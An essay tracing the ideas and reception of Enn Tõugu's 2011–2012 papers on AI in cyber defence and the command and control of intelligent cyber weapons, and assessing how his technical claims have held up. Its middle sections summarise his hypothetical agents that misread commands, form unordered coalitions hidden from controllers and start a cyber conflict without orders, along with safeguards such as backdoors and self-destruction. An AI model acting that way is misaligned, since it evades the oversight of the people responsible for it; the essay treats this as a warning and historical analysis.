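# Influence and reception of Enn Tõugu's work on AI in cyber defense

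## What Tõugu argued about AI and cyber weapons in 2011 and 2012

Enn Tõugu (1935–2020) was an Estonian computer scientist who wrote two papers on AI in cyber conflict late in a long career in programming and AI research. In 2011 he surveyed the AI methods that could help protect networks. In 2012 he wrote about cyber weapons (software built to damage or disrupt an adversary's computer systems) and warned that intelligent ones would be hard to control. Both papers appeared in the proceedings of a yearly conference in Tallinn run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. He published in English as Enn Tyugu, the spelling on the papers and in most citations of them.

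Tõugu came to the subject after half a century of work with computers. Krayneva, Meriste and Sanborn (2023), in *Enn Tyugu*, count him among the pioneers of informatics in Estonia and say that his contacts with leading Soviet research centres helped him keep up theoretical work on programming. According to his Academia Europaea membership entry, *Enn Tõugu*, he headed the software department of Estonia's Institute of Cybernetics from 1976 to 1991, was deputy director of START, the Soviet project for a new generation of computers, from 1986 to 1989, and then taught software engineering at KTH in Sweden until 2000. He was again a leading research scientist at the Institute of Cybernetics from 2005. The entry also lists him as scientist-adviser to the cyber defence centre from 2007, a year before the centre was formally established.

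That centre is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). Estonia proposed it in 2004, after joining the alliance, but it was the politically motivated cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007 that alarmed other governments, according to the CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*. Estonia and six other countries founded the centre on 14 May 2008, and NATO accredited it that October. Its member nations, 39 of them by 2026, staff and fund it. Accredited centres like this one are outside NATO's formal command structure, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026). A paper in the CCDCOE's proceedings is therefore its author's work and not NATO doctrine.

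The CCDCOE has held its International Conference on Cyber Conflict, now known as CyCon, every year since 2009. It brings together lawyers, officers, officials and engineers. More than 600 senior decision-makers attend, according to the Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026), and the 2026 proceedings contain 21 peer-reviewed papers in legal, strategy and technical tracks. In 2011 the organisers used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and accepted about 40% of submissions, according to a note headed *ICCC 2011 programme committee* (2011). Tõugu contributed to that year's volume and was also one of its editors, listed with Christian Czosseck and Thomas Wingfield in the record for the *3rd International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2011).

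### The 2011 survey

In *Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Defense* (2011), Tõugu argued that events in a network happen too fast, and produce too much data, for people to defend it without a good deal of automation. Ordinary automation struggles against attackers who keep changing what they do, because programmers fix its decision rules in advance. Tõugu therefore looked to AI for software that could adapt and learn.

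He sorted the available methods into seven groups:

- neural nets, which are networks of simple computing units that learn to recognise patterns from examples
- expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a store of knowledge written down by specialists
- intelligent agents, programs that start actions themselves, communicate, and decide how to react to their surroundings
- search, the systematic exploration of possible moves or solutions
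- machine learning, in which a program improves its performance from data
- data mining, the extraction of patterns from large collections of records
- constraint solving, which finds answers that satisfy a set of stated conditions

The groups overlap (a neural net is itself a learning system), and the list mixes techniques with ways of organising software.

Tõugu argued that many problems in cyber defence could be solved only with AI. He found that useful applications already existed, above all neural nets in perimeter defence, which guards the boundary between a network and the outside world. He judged neural nets the most widely applicable of the AI methods. For decision support, software that helps people choose a response to an attack, he saw more promise in expert systems. Such decisions require wide knowledge, and he considered intelligent decision support an unsolved problem.

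Tõugu argued that because attackers could also use AI, defenders needed better AI than their opponents. He thought this was true whether or not anyone ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks.

Tõugu was blunter about where attackers were heading in the abstract of a talk he gave in Bergen in 2012. He wrote that research on defence was mostly reactive, with defences following new threats. He thought it "highly probable" that the cyber weapon of the future would be an autonomous intelligent agent with some ability to plan, and he cited the 2011 proceedings for the prediction. His next conference paper discussed who would be in charge of such a weapon.

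### Extending command and control to software

Command and control means setting goals and limits for forces, watching the results and making corrections. In *Command and Control of Cyber Weapons* (2012), Tõugu noted that people commonly understand it to concern only human beings. He wanted to extend it to software that makes decisions and plans its own actions.

Tõugu drew command and control as a loop in which control shapes behaviour, behaviour has effects, and the effects produce information about the situation that feeds back into control. The loop comes from control theory, the engineering discipline behind devices such as thermostats. A thermostat needs only a temperature reading, but Tõugu argued that a military situation cannot be reduced to a few sensor values and that understanding one can be a very hard intellectual problem. He also borrowed a list of what commanders do, from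 establishing intent and setting rules to inspiring people and earning their trust, much of which has no obvious counterpart in software.

Cyber attacks were already partly automated, and Tõugu's main example was the botnet, a network of infected computers that obey a remote operator. In the Golden Cash botnet, which investigators uncovered in 2009, software automatically paid other criminals for each new infection and sold access to the infected machines at $5 to $100 per thousand. The machines reported to a control server concealed behind another website. By 2012 the trade in infected machines had changed little, but operators were replacing the single control server with hierarchies or with peer-to-peer networks, in which infected machines pass instructions among themselves, and these designs required more intelligent software.

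Tõugu saw from the 2011 takedown of the Coreflood botnet how easily an outsider could seize a botnet's command and control. With a court order, the Internet Systems Consortium, an American non-profit, worked with the FBI to take over Coreflood's servers and send shutdown commands to the infected computers.

Tõugu considered botnets simpler than agents because each infected machine did little more than follow orders. He defined agents broadly, as software that takes the initiative, can communicate, and can make some decisions and act on them. An agent operating freely in a network also needs to be robust and able to observe and exploit its surroundings. By this standard, agents already existed. His leading example was Stuxnet, the malware that attacked industrial equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. He treated it as two agents, one that spread selectively towards the target and one that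 stealthily attacked a particular type of Siemens controller.

Tõugu argued that defenders could use agents as well, pointing to simulations in which cooperating agents fended off denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. He also imagined a "cyber police" of mobile agents patrolling networks. This would require solving legal and commercial problems, winning the cooperation of internet providers and keeping adversaries out of the supporting infrastructure.

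### Beliefs, desires and something like emotions

Tõugu examined the internal workings of a more advanced agent to see what could go wrong with such weapons. He warned that the field describes agents in human terms, and that nobody should assume the laws of human behaviour apply to them.

One ingredient is reflection, the use of information about the agent's own state. In its simple form, a program reads data about itself and changes its behaviour accordingly. With what Tõugu called declarative reflection, a subject he had published on in 1996, the agent plans its actions from a model of its situation that includes a model of itself. He considered this the basis for "a kind of consciousness" that could appear in agents.

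The other ingredient is the belief-desire-intention model, an agent design that separates what the agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has decided to do. The model derives from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning. Suppose, for example, that an agent guards an office network.

1. Its beliefs are its current description of the situation: computer 14 is sending files to an unknown address.
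2. Its desires describe the situation it should bring about: no computer sends files to unknown addresses.
3. Comparing the two produces possible goals, such as disconnecting computer 14 or blocking the address.
4. The goal that the agent selects for action becomes an intention.
5. The agent then takes a plan from a stored library, or builds a new one from what it knows.

Tõugu thought most of this straightforward to program. Planning was the hard part.

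Tõugu suggested that people's emotions help determine which of their goals comes first. Agents in 2012 had only priorities, numbers that rank one action above another. He expected designers to develop a mechanism comparable to emotions for controlling these priorities, and he sketched the simplest version. It sorts an agent's many priorities, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, into a much smaller number of groups, *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₖ, so that all the priorities in a group depend on the agent's state *s* in a similar way. Each group then needs only one function, *f*ᵢ(*s*), to calculate its priorities. Each function acts like an emotion, and *k* functions replace *n* separate rules. A fuller model would let the groups affect one another.

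The invented office agent can serve as an example again, with made-up numbers. Its state is a single alarm level *a* between 0 and 1, and each of its four actions has a base weight. Disconnecting a suspect computer (weight 10) and blocking unfamiliar traffic (weight 8) belong to a group that resembles fear, with the function *f*₁ = *a*. Installing updates (weight 5) and archiving logs (weight 3) belong to a group that resembles calm, with the function *f*₂ = 1 − *a*. Each action's priority is its weight times its group's function.

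| Action | Priority at *a* = 0.1 | Priority at *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a suspect computer | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Block unfamiliar traffic | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Install updates | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Archive logs | 2.7 | 0.3 |

One change in the alarm level reorders everything the agent does. This saves the designer work, but a single bad reading can upset all the priorities at once.

### How control could fail

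Tõugu expected commanders to give agents only general goals and some initial commands, leaving the agents to work out specific goals and detailed plans. The control loop still applies, and an adversary could attack any link in it. His example was the American RQ-170 drone that Iran was reported to have captured in 2011, possibly by feeding it false GPS data. If the report was right, the attack targeted the link between effects and situation information.

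Agents could also go wrong without an enemy's help, because their independence makes them harder to predict. Tõugu named three threats.

Tõugu thought that an agent misinterpreting a command was perhaps the most common danger and in principle the easiest to avoid. Computer scientists can verify communication protocols, the fixed formats in which programs exchange messages, although the work is still complicated. Commands that go beyond fixed formats also raise problems of meaning, so he advised keeping the command language as simple as possible.

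Tõugu considered it much harder to prevent an agent from misunderstanding its situation. Networks contain many operating systems, platforms and protocols, and designers may not know what environment their agent will end up in. He recommended restricting agents to known platforms. He also wanted designers to improve agents' awareness of their situation, and to verify it or at least test it carefully for safety.

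The last of the three was "unexpected emotions", by which Tõugu meant wrong priorities. A false alarm, for example, might push an agent into the equivalent of panic. Designers would struggle to foresee every combination of circumstances that could lead to wrong priorities.

He expected most agents to work in groups, negotiating with one another and producing complex joint behaviour in pursuit of the commander's general goals. This would give the commander less control over each agent and make it practically impossible to check the outcome for every situation. Agents with too much autonomy could also form unwanted coalitions, combining in ways that nobody ordered. Human controllers might not notice, since they could observe only part of the communication between agents.

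Tõugu's safeguards for this case were mostly emergency measures. Designers might have to build in backdoors (hidden means of access) that would let the owner regain control, and a way to force an agent's destruction. Controllers would need a channel for sending emergency messages to many agents at once. An agent that had received no commands for some time could destroy itself. He also wanted carefully chosen constraints on agents' behaviour, which he compared to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid robots to harm people. He remarked that such laws are easy to state but take more effort to implement than one may expect.

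### The scenario of 2030 and 2045

Tõugu closed with a story he called "scary" and offered as a warning. In it, by 2030 developers have turned Stuxnet into a general weapon that autonomously penetrates industrial control systems. Botnets have grown from passive programs into armies of fairly intelligent artificial fighters, which do great harm to national infrastructure until defenders build their own multi-agent systems. The defending agents have the advantage because they can communicate freely, while the attackers have to hide. To increase this advantage, their designers give the defending agents more autonomy, including the ability to set new goals. This is convenient, and people pay less attention to security.

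By 2045 this has turned out to be a mistake. The agents' willingness and ability to pursue their own goals cause more trouble than their intelligence. Agents start a cyber conflict without orders. The defending side clearly belongs to one country, but the attackers seem to come from several, apparently in a coalition the agents formed themselves. It takes a lot of diplomacy to resolve the matter.

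The story is a slightly modified version of one in Tõugu's chapter *When computers become too smart* (2012). There he defined knowledge, thinking, reflection and consciousness as approximations of the psychological concepts, and used them to trace how networks might evolve over the coming decades. His forecast assumes that computing will move from processing data to processing knowledge, and that the intelligence of computers will grow along the same path as hardware performance. He repeated both assumptions in the Bergen abstract.

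Neither assumption requires AGI, and Tõugu said explicitly that the scenario did not depend on it. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for both the idea of AGI and an analysis of AI's global dangers. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with AI that might surpass human intelligence. As Tõugu understood it, the case for AGI rested on the assumption that programs learning without supervision would gain knowledge explosively. He accepted that this was possible in principle, but unsupervised learning had not reached the conceptual level needed to understand the world in general, and he saw no sign that it would in the foreseeable future.

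Tõugu worried even about agents only somewhat more capable than Stuxnet, if there were many of them and they had too much freedom. He concluded that "the more intelligent software becomes the more difficult it will be to control". He considered it practically impossible to prove mathematically, using formal methods, that an intelligent cyber weapon would be safe for its own users. He still recommended strict constraints and careful testing, but conceded that no one could verify that an agent would always keep to the constraints.

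## Who cited the papers and what they took from them

Two surveys of AI in cyber defence closely follow the opening of Tõugu's 2011 paper. The influence of his 2012 warnings about control is harder to trace. A 2014 policy paper repeats them in detail, but the NATO researchers who later designed an autonomous defence agent do not list him among the sources for their design.

A later work can resemble an earlier one for several reasons, and four relations are worth keeping apart:

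- a passing citation, where a writer lists a paper as background for a definition or a fact
- use of an argument, where a writer takes over a claim, credits it and reasons from it
- reuse of wording, where the same phrases turn up in both texts
- anticipation, where Tõugu said something first and nothing shows that the later writer took it from him

A reference is easy to check, but a writer can cite a paper without needing it. Matching phrases show that two texts are connected, perhaps through a third, but not whether the later writer gave credit. That Tõugu's work anticipated a later paper without influencing it is the least certain finding, because people read plenty that they never cite. A citation count is little help because it counts passing mentions the same as real use and misses borrowing without a reference.

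### Heinl's policy paper

Caitríona Heinl, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, used both papers at length. Her contribution to NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* discusses active cyber defence, meaning proactive measures against malicious activity, and the policy problems of using intelligent agents for it. Four of its 53 footnotes cite Tõugu's 2011 paper, and five cite the 2012 paper.

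Heinl makes some of these citations in passing. For example, she takes her definition of an intelligent agent from the 2012 paper and a general description of AI from the 2011 one. For her main argument, she relies on the 2011 paper to support the claim that AI gives software the flexibility and learning capability that fixed automation lacks, and to support the need for intelligent decision support and rapid situation assessment.

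Besides Tõugu's work, she supported this case with a US Defense Department report of January 2013, which described system administrators as overworked, inadequately trained and lacking the automation that would free them for serious problems. Attackers can compromise a system within minutes, and defenders may not notice for months. Heinl concluded that AI would be particularly valuable in the early stages of an attack, when defenders still have a chance to take the initiative.

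Heinl took the warnings from the 2012 paper. She repeats Tõugu's account of how an agent could escape its commander's control, but omits the "unexpected emotions". She also repeats his safeguards, which range from known platforms to self-destruction after a loss of contact.

Her wording changes these claims slightly. She writes that "experts warn" that more intelligent software could be harder to control, but the footnote names only Tõugu, who wrote that it "will be" harder.

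Tõugu had written mainly for people who would design or command agents. Besides summarising his work, Heinl asked what governments should do about people who ignore the safeguards. States or criminals who want a harmful agent have no reason to build in restraints. She thought a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce, and expected a treaty to raise its own difficulties. She wanted both technical and legal safeguards, guidelines that work through possible scenarios, and a public debate before opinions became fixed.

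Heinl also pointed out that an AI tool used for active defence might break the law even if it followed its instructions perfectly. Active defence can mean watching an intruder inside one's own network, which seems to be legal, or breaking into the attacker's machines, which is generally illegal. She therefore advised organisations to establish what the law allows before using AI for such measures.

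Her paper clearly uses Tõugu's argument. He sat on the programme committee for the 2014 conference, whose members reviewed and selected the papers. The volume does not record who reviewed which paper, so his membership is not evidence that he helped accept hers. But his work was well known at that conference, so a citation there is weaker evidence of wide influence than one from a field with no connection to Tallinn.

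### Surveys that repeat the case for AI

Şeker's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques / Applications in Cyber Defense* (2019), which lists the CCDCOE as the author's affiliation, is the closest match to Tõugu's wording, and the two abstracts share several phrases. It reviews much the same ground as Tõugu did eight years earlier.

| Tõugu's abstract, 2011 | Şeker's abstract, 2019 |
|---|---|
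| "it is difficult to develop software with conventional fixed algorithms" | "it is difficult to develop software with conventional fixed algorithms" |
| "dynamically evolving attacks in networks" | "dynamically evolving attacks on networks" |
| "flexibility and learning capability to software" | "flexibility and learning capability" |
| "solved successfully only when methods of artificial intelligence are being used" | "successfully solved only when artificial intelligence methods are used" |

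The argument also follows the same order, from the limits of people and of fixed programs to the need for AI. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Şeker's abstract contains no references, as is normal, but the body of the paper cites Tõugu. It refers to his 2011 paper in three places: on the weakness of hard-wired logic, on hardware for neural nets, and on the difference between agents and ordinary software objects. It also cites five works that Tõugu wrote with others, on subjects such as choosing security measures and constraint solving, so he is an author of six of the 44 works in the reference list. Şeker's paper therefore both reuses wording from the 2011 paper and cites it, but the texts do not show how the abstract came to be written.

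Şeker's classification of AI methods is also close to Tõugu's. The survey's six headings are Tõugu's seven groups in the same order, except that data mining comes under learning. Some of the examples are newer, such as AI2, an MIT system that combines machine learning with human analysts' judgement to detect attacks.

Şeker mentions a "cyber police" of mobile agents that could become possible once legal and commercial problems are solved. Tõugu described the same idea, with the same conditions, in his 2011 survey, but Şeker attributes it to a 2010 paper by Bernd Stahl and colleagues on the ethics and law of AI in computer security. That paper is older than both of Tõugu's conference papers, so the idea may not be Tõugu's own.

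Şeker's survey does not list the 2012 paper or include its warnings. Among other features, Şeker wants an intrusion detection system to need minimal human supervision. That is sensible for software that raises alarms, but more troublesome when the software can also act on them. A reader who knew Tõugu only through this survey would see him as an advocate of AI in defence and miss his doubts about controlling it.

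Bogatinov, Bogdanoski and Angelevski (2017), in *AI-Based Cyber Defense for More Secure Cyberspace*, also argue for AI in wording close to Tõugu's. They write in their introduction that people cannot handle the data without "considerable automation", and they contrast "conventional, fixed algorithms" with "dynamically evolving attacks". The next words, "This situation can be handled by applying", also introduce AI in Tõugu's abstract. Their chapter emphasises neural nets, expert systems and intelligent agents, the first three groups in his survey.

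The phrases in the chapter come from Tõugu's text, either directly or through another survey that had repeated it. Bogatinov and colleagues add their own technical model for AI-based defence, in which either a person stays involved in the response or the system responds automatically.

These surveys are evidence that other people found Tõugu's wording of the case for AI convenient, but they do not independently confirm that case. The same argument appears in three abstracts or introductions in nearly the same words, so its strength depends on the evidence Tõugu had in 2011.

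### Neighbours who did not cite him

A year after Tõugu's warning, Alessandro Guarino, an Italian security consultant, wrote about autonomous agents for attack in the same conference's proceedings, NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*. None of his 13 references is to Tõugu, though their subjects overlap so much that one would expect a citation.

Guarino called command and control of autonomous agents a difficult problem. Precise goals, set in advance, would help keep an agent within the law, but commanders would be tempted to give it more freedom to exploit unexpected opportunities. They would also have to decide whether an agent should only send information back or also receive orders, including an order to destroy itself. A group of cooperating agents with no central controller would be especially hard for an enemy to disable.

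Guarino reached these problems differently, starting from a definition by the computer scientists Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in which an agent senses its environment and acts on it over time to pursue its own agenda. He added that a true autonomous agent must have an internal model of its surroundings and be able to learn, possibly to the point of changing its own goals.

By this standard Stuxnet was not an autonomous agent. It had no model of the network it was running on, did not learn, and chose its targets by criteria its programmers had fixed. Its activity was also not continuous. Tõugu, using a looser definition, had counted the same malware as two agents. Guarino neither adopted nor disputed this view, which is consistent with his having worked independently of the 2012 paper but does not prove that he had never read it.

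Guarino's paper also dealt at length with law. He thought that existing international law would apply to autonomous agents as it does to other weapons, but that responsibility could become unclear. If an agent exceeded its task and attacked something its makers had not foreseen, it might be uncertain whether their state was responsible. He suggested that a future treaty might require identifying marks in an agent's code. A year later, Heinl combined Guarino's legal questions with Tõugu's technical warnings and cited both men.

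The theme of NATO CCD COE's 2013 conference, automated methods, explains the timing of Guarino's paper and why several people were writing about control at once. Jody Prescott, of West Point's Center for the Rule of Law, argued in the same volume that the speed of cyber operations would force commanders to rely on autonomous decision-making processes. Commanders would still have to obey the law of armed conflict and could face criminal responsibility for violations. A shared interest in command is therefore weak evidence that one writer had read another.

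In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, a third paper from the 2013 conference, Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Tõugu did. They examined 18 pieces of malware released between 1982 and 2012 to see how their creators had limited them. Even the early ones had controls. Many checked whether a machine was already infected, and later ones checked dates, operating systems, language settings or network addresses before acting.

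Raymond and colleagues divided such controls by who makes the decision. With passive control, the malware checks its surroundings and follows rules written into its code. With active control, an outside operator sends commands or new code. A hybrid might check a machine's configuration to determine whether to contact the operator. The researchers concluded that developers with good intelligence about the target could target cyber weapons very narrowly and greatly reduce harm to bystanders.

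Stuxnet was their best example, and it supports both sides. It attacked only certain Siemens controllers connected to particular arrangements of frequency converters, which regulate motor speed. For one controller model, at least 33 converters had to be attached. Stuxnet did nothing on other machines, so it caused little damage outside Iran. But it was also supposed to delete itself from USB drives after three infections and to delete itself after 21 days, and neither control worked. It spread to several countries, which led to its discovery in 2010.

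None of the 2013 paper's 33 references is to Tõugu. This omission is more significant than Guarino's because two of the paper's authors, Robert Fanelli and Gregory Conti, had presented a paper at the 2012 conference where Tõugu gave his warning, and the 2013 paper builds on the one they presented there.

They may have seen no reason to, since their weapons attack only after finding certain hardware, which a designer can list. Tõugu worried about agents that would work out their own goals and plans, for which no designer could write a complete list in advance. His safeguards, such as restricting platforms and providing for self-destruction, anticipate some of the later framework. But Raymond and colleagues found their examples in malware that was often decades old, so they did not need Tõugu to suggest such safeguards.

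### NATO's autonomous defence agent

NATO's most ambitious project on this subject began in September 2016, when the alliance's science and technology organisation set up a research group on intelligent agents for cyber defence. The group designed AICA, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, to protect military vehicles and networks when human specialists are absent or out of contact. An AICA would monitor the systems around it, recognise an attack, plan a response and carry it out, cooperating with other agents where possible.

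*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) has 21 references, none of them to Tõugu. The group's agents, which patrol a friendly network and fight hostile software, nonetheless sound much like the defending side in his scenario of 2030. The paper says that people had "long" envisaged intelligent agents for this purpose, and cites a 2005 report by Martin Stytz, David Lichtblau and Sheila Banks for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, which predates Tõugu's survey by six years.

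The design can also be explained without Tõugu's influence. Theron and colleagues based the architecture on the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes how an agent senses its environment, models it and chooses actions. Guarino used the same textbook for his account of agents. Designs as general as an agent that perceives, plans and acts may look alike because they draw on the same book.

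The group's longest account of the design, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), is a little more suggestive. This release, dated September 2019, substantially revises an earlier report. Its reference list includes papers by Guarino (2013) and Heinl (2014), and a separate bibliography includes the report by Stytz, Lichtblau and Banks. Neither lists Tõugu. Kott, Théron and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously discussed an agent with AICA's purposes, capabilities and architecture.

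*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) summarises a workshop that the group held in Prague in October 2017. Its section on preventing harmful behaviour recommends Guarino's 2013 paper as further reading, but nothing by Tõugu. The section also proposes manual overrides and backdoors, as Tõugu had in 2012. Guarino is one possible link between Tõugu and the project, since he co-authored this report and another from the same group.

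Guarino clearly influenced the workshop report. He and two colleagues sketched a small example agent in it and defined the agent by the six conditions he had set out in 2013, in much the same words. The report has no comparable link to Tõugu. Guarino had not cited Tõugu in 2013, so his presence in the group shows only that someone there knew the Tallinn conference well. Others in the group did too, since researchers from the CCDCOE helped to write all three AICA documents.

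The path through Heinl is better documented. She cited Tõugu nine times and repeated his warnings and safeguards, and Kott and colleagues list her paper in the second release. Someone in the group could have learned his ideas from her paper without reading his. But the citation does not show which of her points the group used, and her paper covers much besides Tõugu's work. On this evidence, Tõugu anticipated parts of AICA, and his ideas may have reached its designers through Heinl's paper.

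Influence on official NATO policy would be harder still to establish. The second AICA release carries a notice that its findings are not an official position of the US Army, and it only recommends that NATO encourage such research. By contrast, NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations (AJP-3.20) and its AI strategy state what allied governments have agreed. Such texts seldom credit individual researchers, so Tõugu's absence from them would prove little.

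Similarity to Tõugu's ideas is also weak evidence of his influence. Under the AI strategy that NATO adopted in 2021, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Tõugu had wanted owners to be able to regain control of their agents, but engineers commonly want a way to shut a system down. To connect the strategy with him, a historian would need drafts, minutes or the recollections of the people who wrote it.

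## How the technical picture of 2011 has held up

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of Tõugu's 2011 survey by name. The later surveys, including Şeker's, repeated its case for AI without testing it. But other researchers criticised the methods Tõugu recommended, some before he wrote the survey.

Tõugu's broadest claims were that defenders need adaptable software and better AI than their attackers have. These claims do not depend on any particular method, and they have held up well. His views on neural nets, expert systems and unsupervised learning were based on the state of the field around 2011, and only some of them have held up.

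### Neural nets on test data and on live networks

Tõugu based his confidence in neural nets on the applications he found in published papers, and it proved a good guess about where research would go. Deep learning, which uses neural nets with many layers, grew rapidly in the following years, once researchers had fast graphics processors and large collections of labelled examples. The extra layers let a network learn which features of the data matter, whereas specialists previously had to choose them. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research* (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023), a brief for the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists some type of neural net for eight of ten security functions, including intrusion and phishing detection.

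In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Loaiza, Birdwell and colleagues (2019) examined surveys of the field for a US Army software project. One survey covered 34 intrusion detection methods with published accuracy figures, and 28 of them were at least 90% accurate. Despite their popularity, neural nets were not clearly better than the other methods.

Loaiza and colleagues thought false alarms got too little attention in this survey. Attacks make up a tiny share of traffic, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99 of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The detector is 99.9% accurate, but it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside 99 real ones, so only about one alert in eleven is an attack. Only two of the 18 studies that gave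 a false-alarm rate reported 0.1% or less, and Loaiza and colleagues were suspicious of one of those because its reported results were perfect.

Test data can also make a detector look better than it is. Researchers usually split one recorded dataset in two, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts come from the same network, so a detector can score well by learning that network's peculiarities. According to *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), many of the hundreds of published proposals report near-perfect results that have not carried over to practical networks. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes a study in which four classifiers that were nearly perfect on their original dataset performed at chance level on independent variants of it.

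*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) shows in an experiment how large the drop can be. The researchers paired Suricata, a detector that uses rules written by people, with a random forest, a learning method in which many decision trees vote. They measured the forest's F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of alarms that are real and *R* is the share of attacks detected. On records held back from a public benchmark, the forest scored about 0.97 out of a possible 1.

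The researchers then ran both detectors on a recording of laboratory traffic that contained 105 attacks. Suricata detected 61 of them and raised 97 false alarms. The forest raised one alarm, which was correct, and missed the other 104 attacks, for an F1 score of about 0.02. A stricter mode also missed nearly all the attacks, because it required the two detectors to agree.

Unrealistic test data is a problem for neural nets as well as random forests. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) re-examines Kitsune, a detector built from autoencoders, which are neural nets trained to reproduce normal traffic. Kitsune flags traffic they reproduce badly as suspicious. The test recording covered 119 minutes on a small network of three PCs and nine smart devices. After 74 minutes the Mirai botnet began to spread, and all the harmless activity seemed to stop. The attack was so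 conspicuous that a boxplot, a simple statistical tool for spotting unusual values, performed about as well as Kitsune overall and better at low false-alarm rates.

Much of this could have been known in 2011. Researchers had comprehensively criticised the widely used DARPA test data in 2000, according to *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network Gateway* (2017). In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why intrusion detection is harder than other uses of machine learning. *Mind the Gap* (2020) lists their six reasons, including the serious consequences of errors, the enormous variety of normal traffic and the presence of an adversary. Learning methods are also better at recognising what resembles past examples than at noticing what differs from them, which severely limits them against new attacks.

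There was already stronger evidence for machine learning outside the intrusion detection literature. Loaiza and colleagues describe a Google system that evaluated hundreds of millions of web pages in the first half of 2009 and automatically blacklisted 165,382 phishing pages, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. They say it used logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural net. Google trained it on a rolling three months of its own data, so the training pages were similar to those it had to classify. Tõugu was right that useful applications existed, but by 2011 he had good reason to trust published test scores less. The training data also probably mattered more than the choice of neural nets.

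### Expert systems and the cost of writing knowledge down

Tõugu's preference for expert systems in decision support looked old-fashioned even in 2011. The 2018 slide presentation *Future of Cyber Security Enabled by AI* dates the expert-systems boom to 1980–88 and the bust to 1988–93.

In an expert system, a program called an inference engine applies the stored rules to the facts of a case. One rule might be that a computer sending large files to an unknown address at night is probably compromised. Another might be that staff should isolate a compromised computer unless it runs an essential service. If a computer sends such files at night and runs no essential service, the engine combines the two rules and recommends isolating it. The engine can also show which rules it used.

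Engineers build a rule-based system by interviewing specialists, who often cannot fully explain their own judgement, and turning the answers into rules. The system cannot account for backups, for instance, until someone adds a rule that large transfers at night may be harmless. Each new rule can conflict with older ones, and the rules need continual updating because networks and attacks keep changing. The effort is greatest for problems that draw on wide knowledge, which is how Tõugu described decision support.

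He still had a reasonable case, because people who must act on advice want to know the reasons for it, and the neural nets of the time offered little explanation. One of the surveys that Loaiza and colleagues examined made a similar point. It judged neural nets poorly suited to detecting known attacks because analysts need signatures they can read.

The table of methods by Ntalampiras and colleagues does not include expert systems, but this is weak evidence that expert systems failed, because the table covers only machine learning. Most of the EU-funded projects that the agency had reviewed also concentrated on machine learning, and the brief says that public funders may have neglected other kinds of AI. Detection tools still use hand-written knowledge, such as Suricata's rules, but Suricata mainly matches traffic against patterns and does not reason about which response to recommend.

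Language models, programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text, now do much of what Tõugu wanted from expert systems. They can read a description of an incident, relate it to what they learned in training and propose a response in ordinary language. Specialists still have to write down what they know, but they can do it in manuals, incident reports and standards meant for other people, without first turning it into rules.

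*From Detection to Response* (2026) describes one such system. Neural nets detect an intrusion, a search component retrieves documents, and a language model uses them to explain how to respond. The search found relevant material in 97% of cases and took 1.8 seconds on average. The explanations cited guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, in 93.3% of cases and MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, in 86.7%. These figures don't measure whether the advice was correct, so they don't show how far the system solves Tõugu's problem.

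The same paper treats a false-positive rate below 5% as low enough to prevent alert fatigue, the tendency of overworked analysts to ignore warnings. On the imaginary network with a million connections a day, a 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day, and fluent explanations of each one from a language model would not help much.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Tõugu wrote in 2011 that general translation needs AGI, because a translator may have to draw on knowledge from any field of human activity. In a paper in NATO CCD COE's *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, he added doubts about unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data. He acknowledged that such learning already worked in data mining, but saw "no signs" that it would lead to conceptual knowledge.

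This was his clearest mistake. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in ordinary text. The text supplies its own answers, so people do not have to label it. For a text of *T* words, training reduces the average penalty

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave only 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the penalty smaller.

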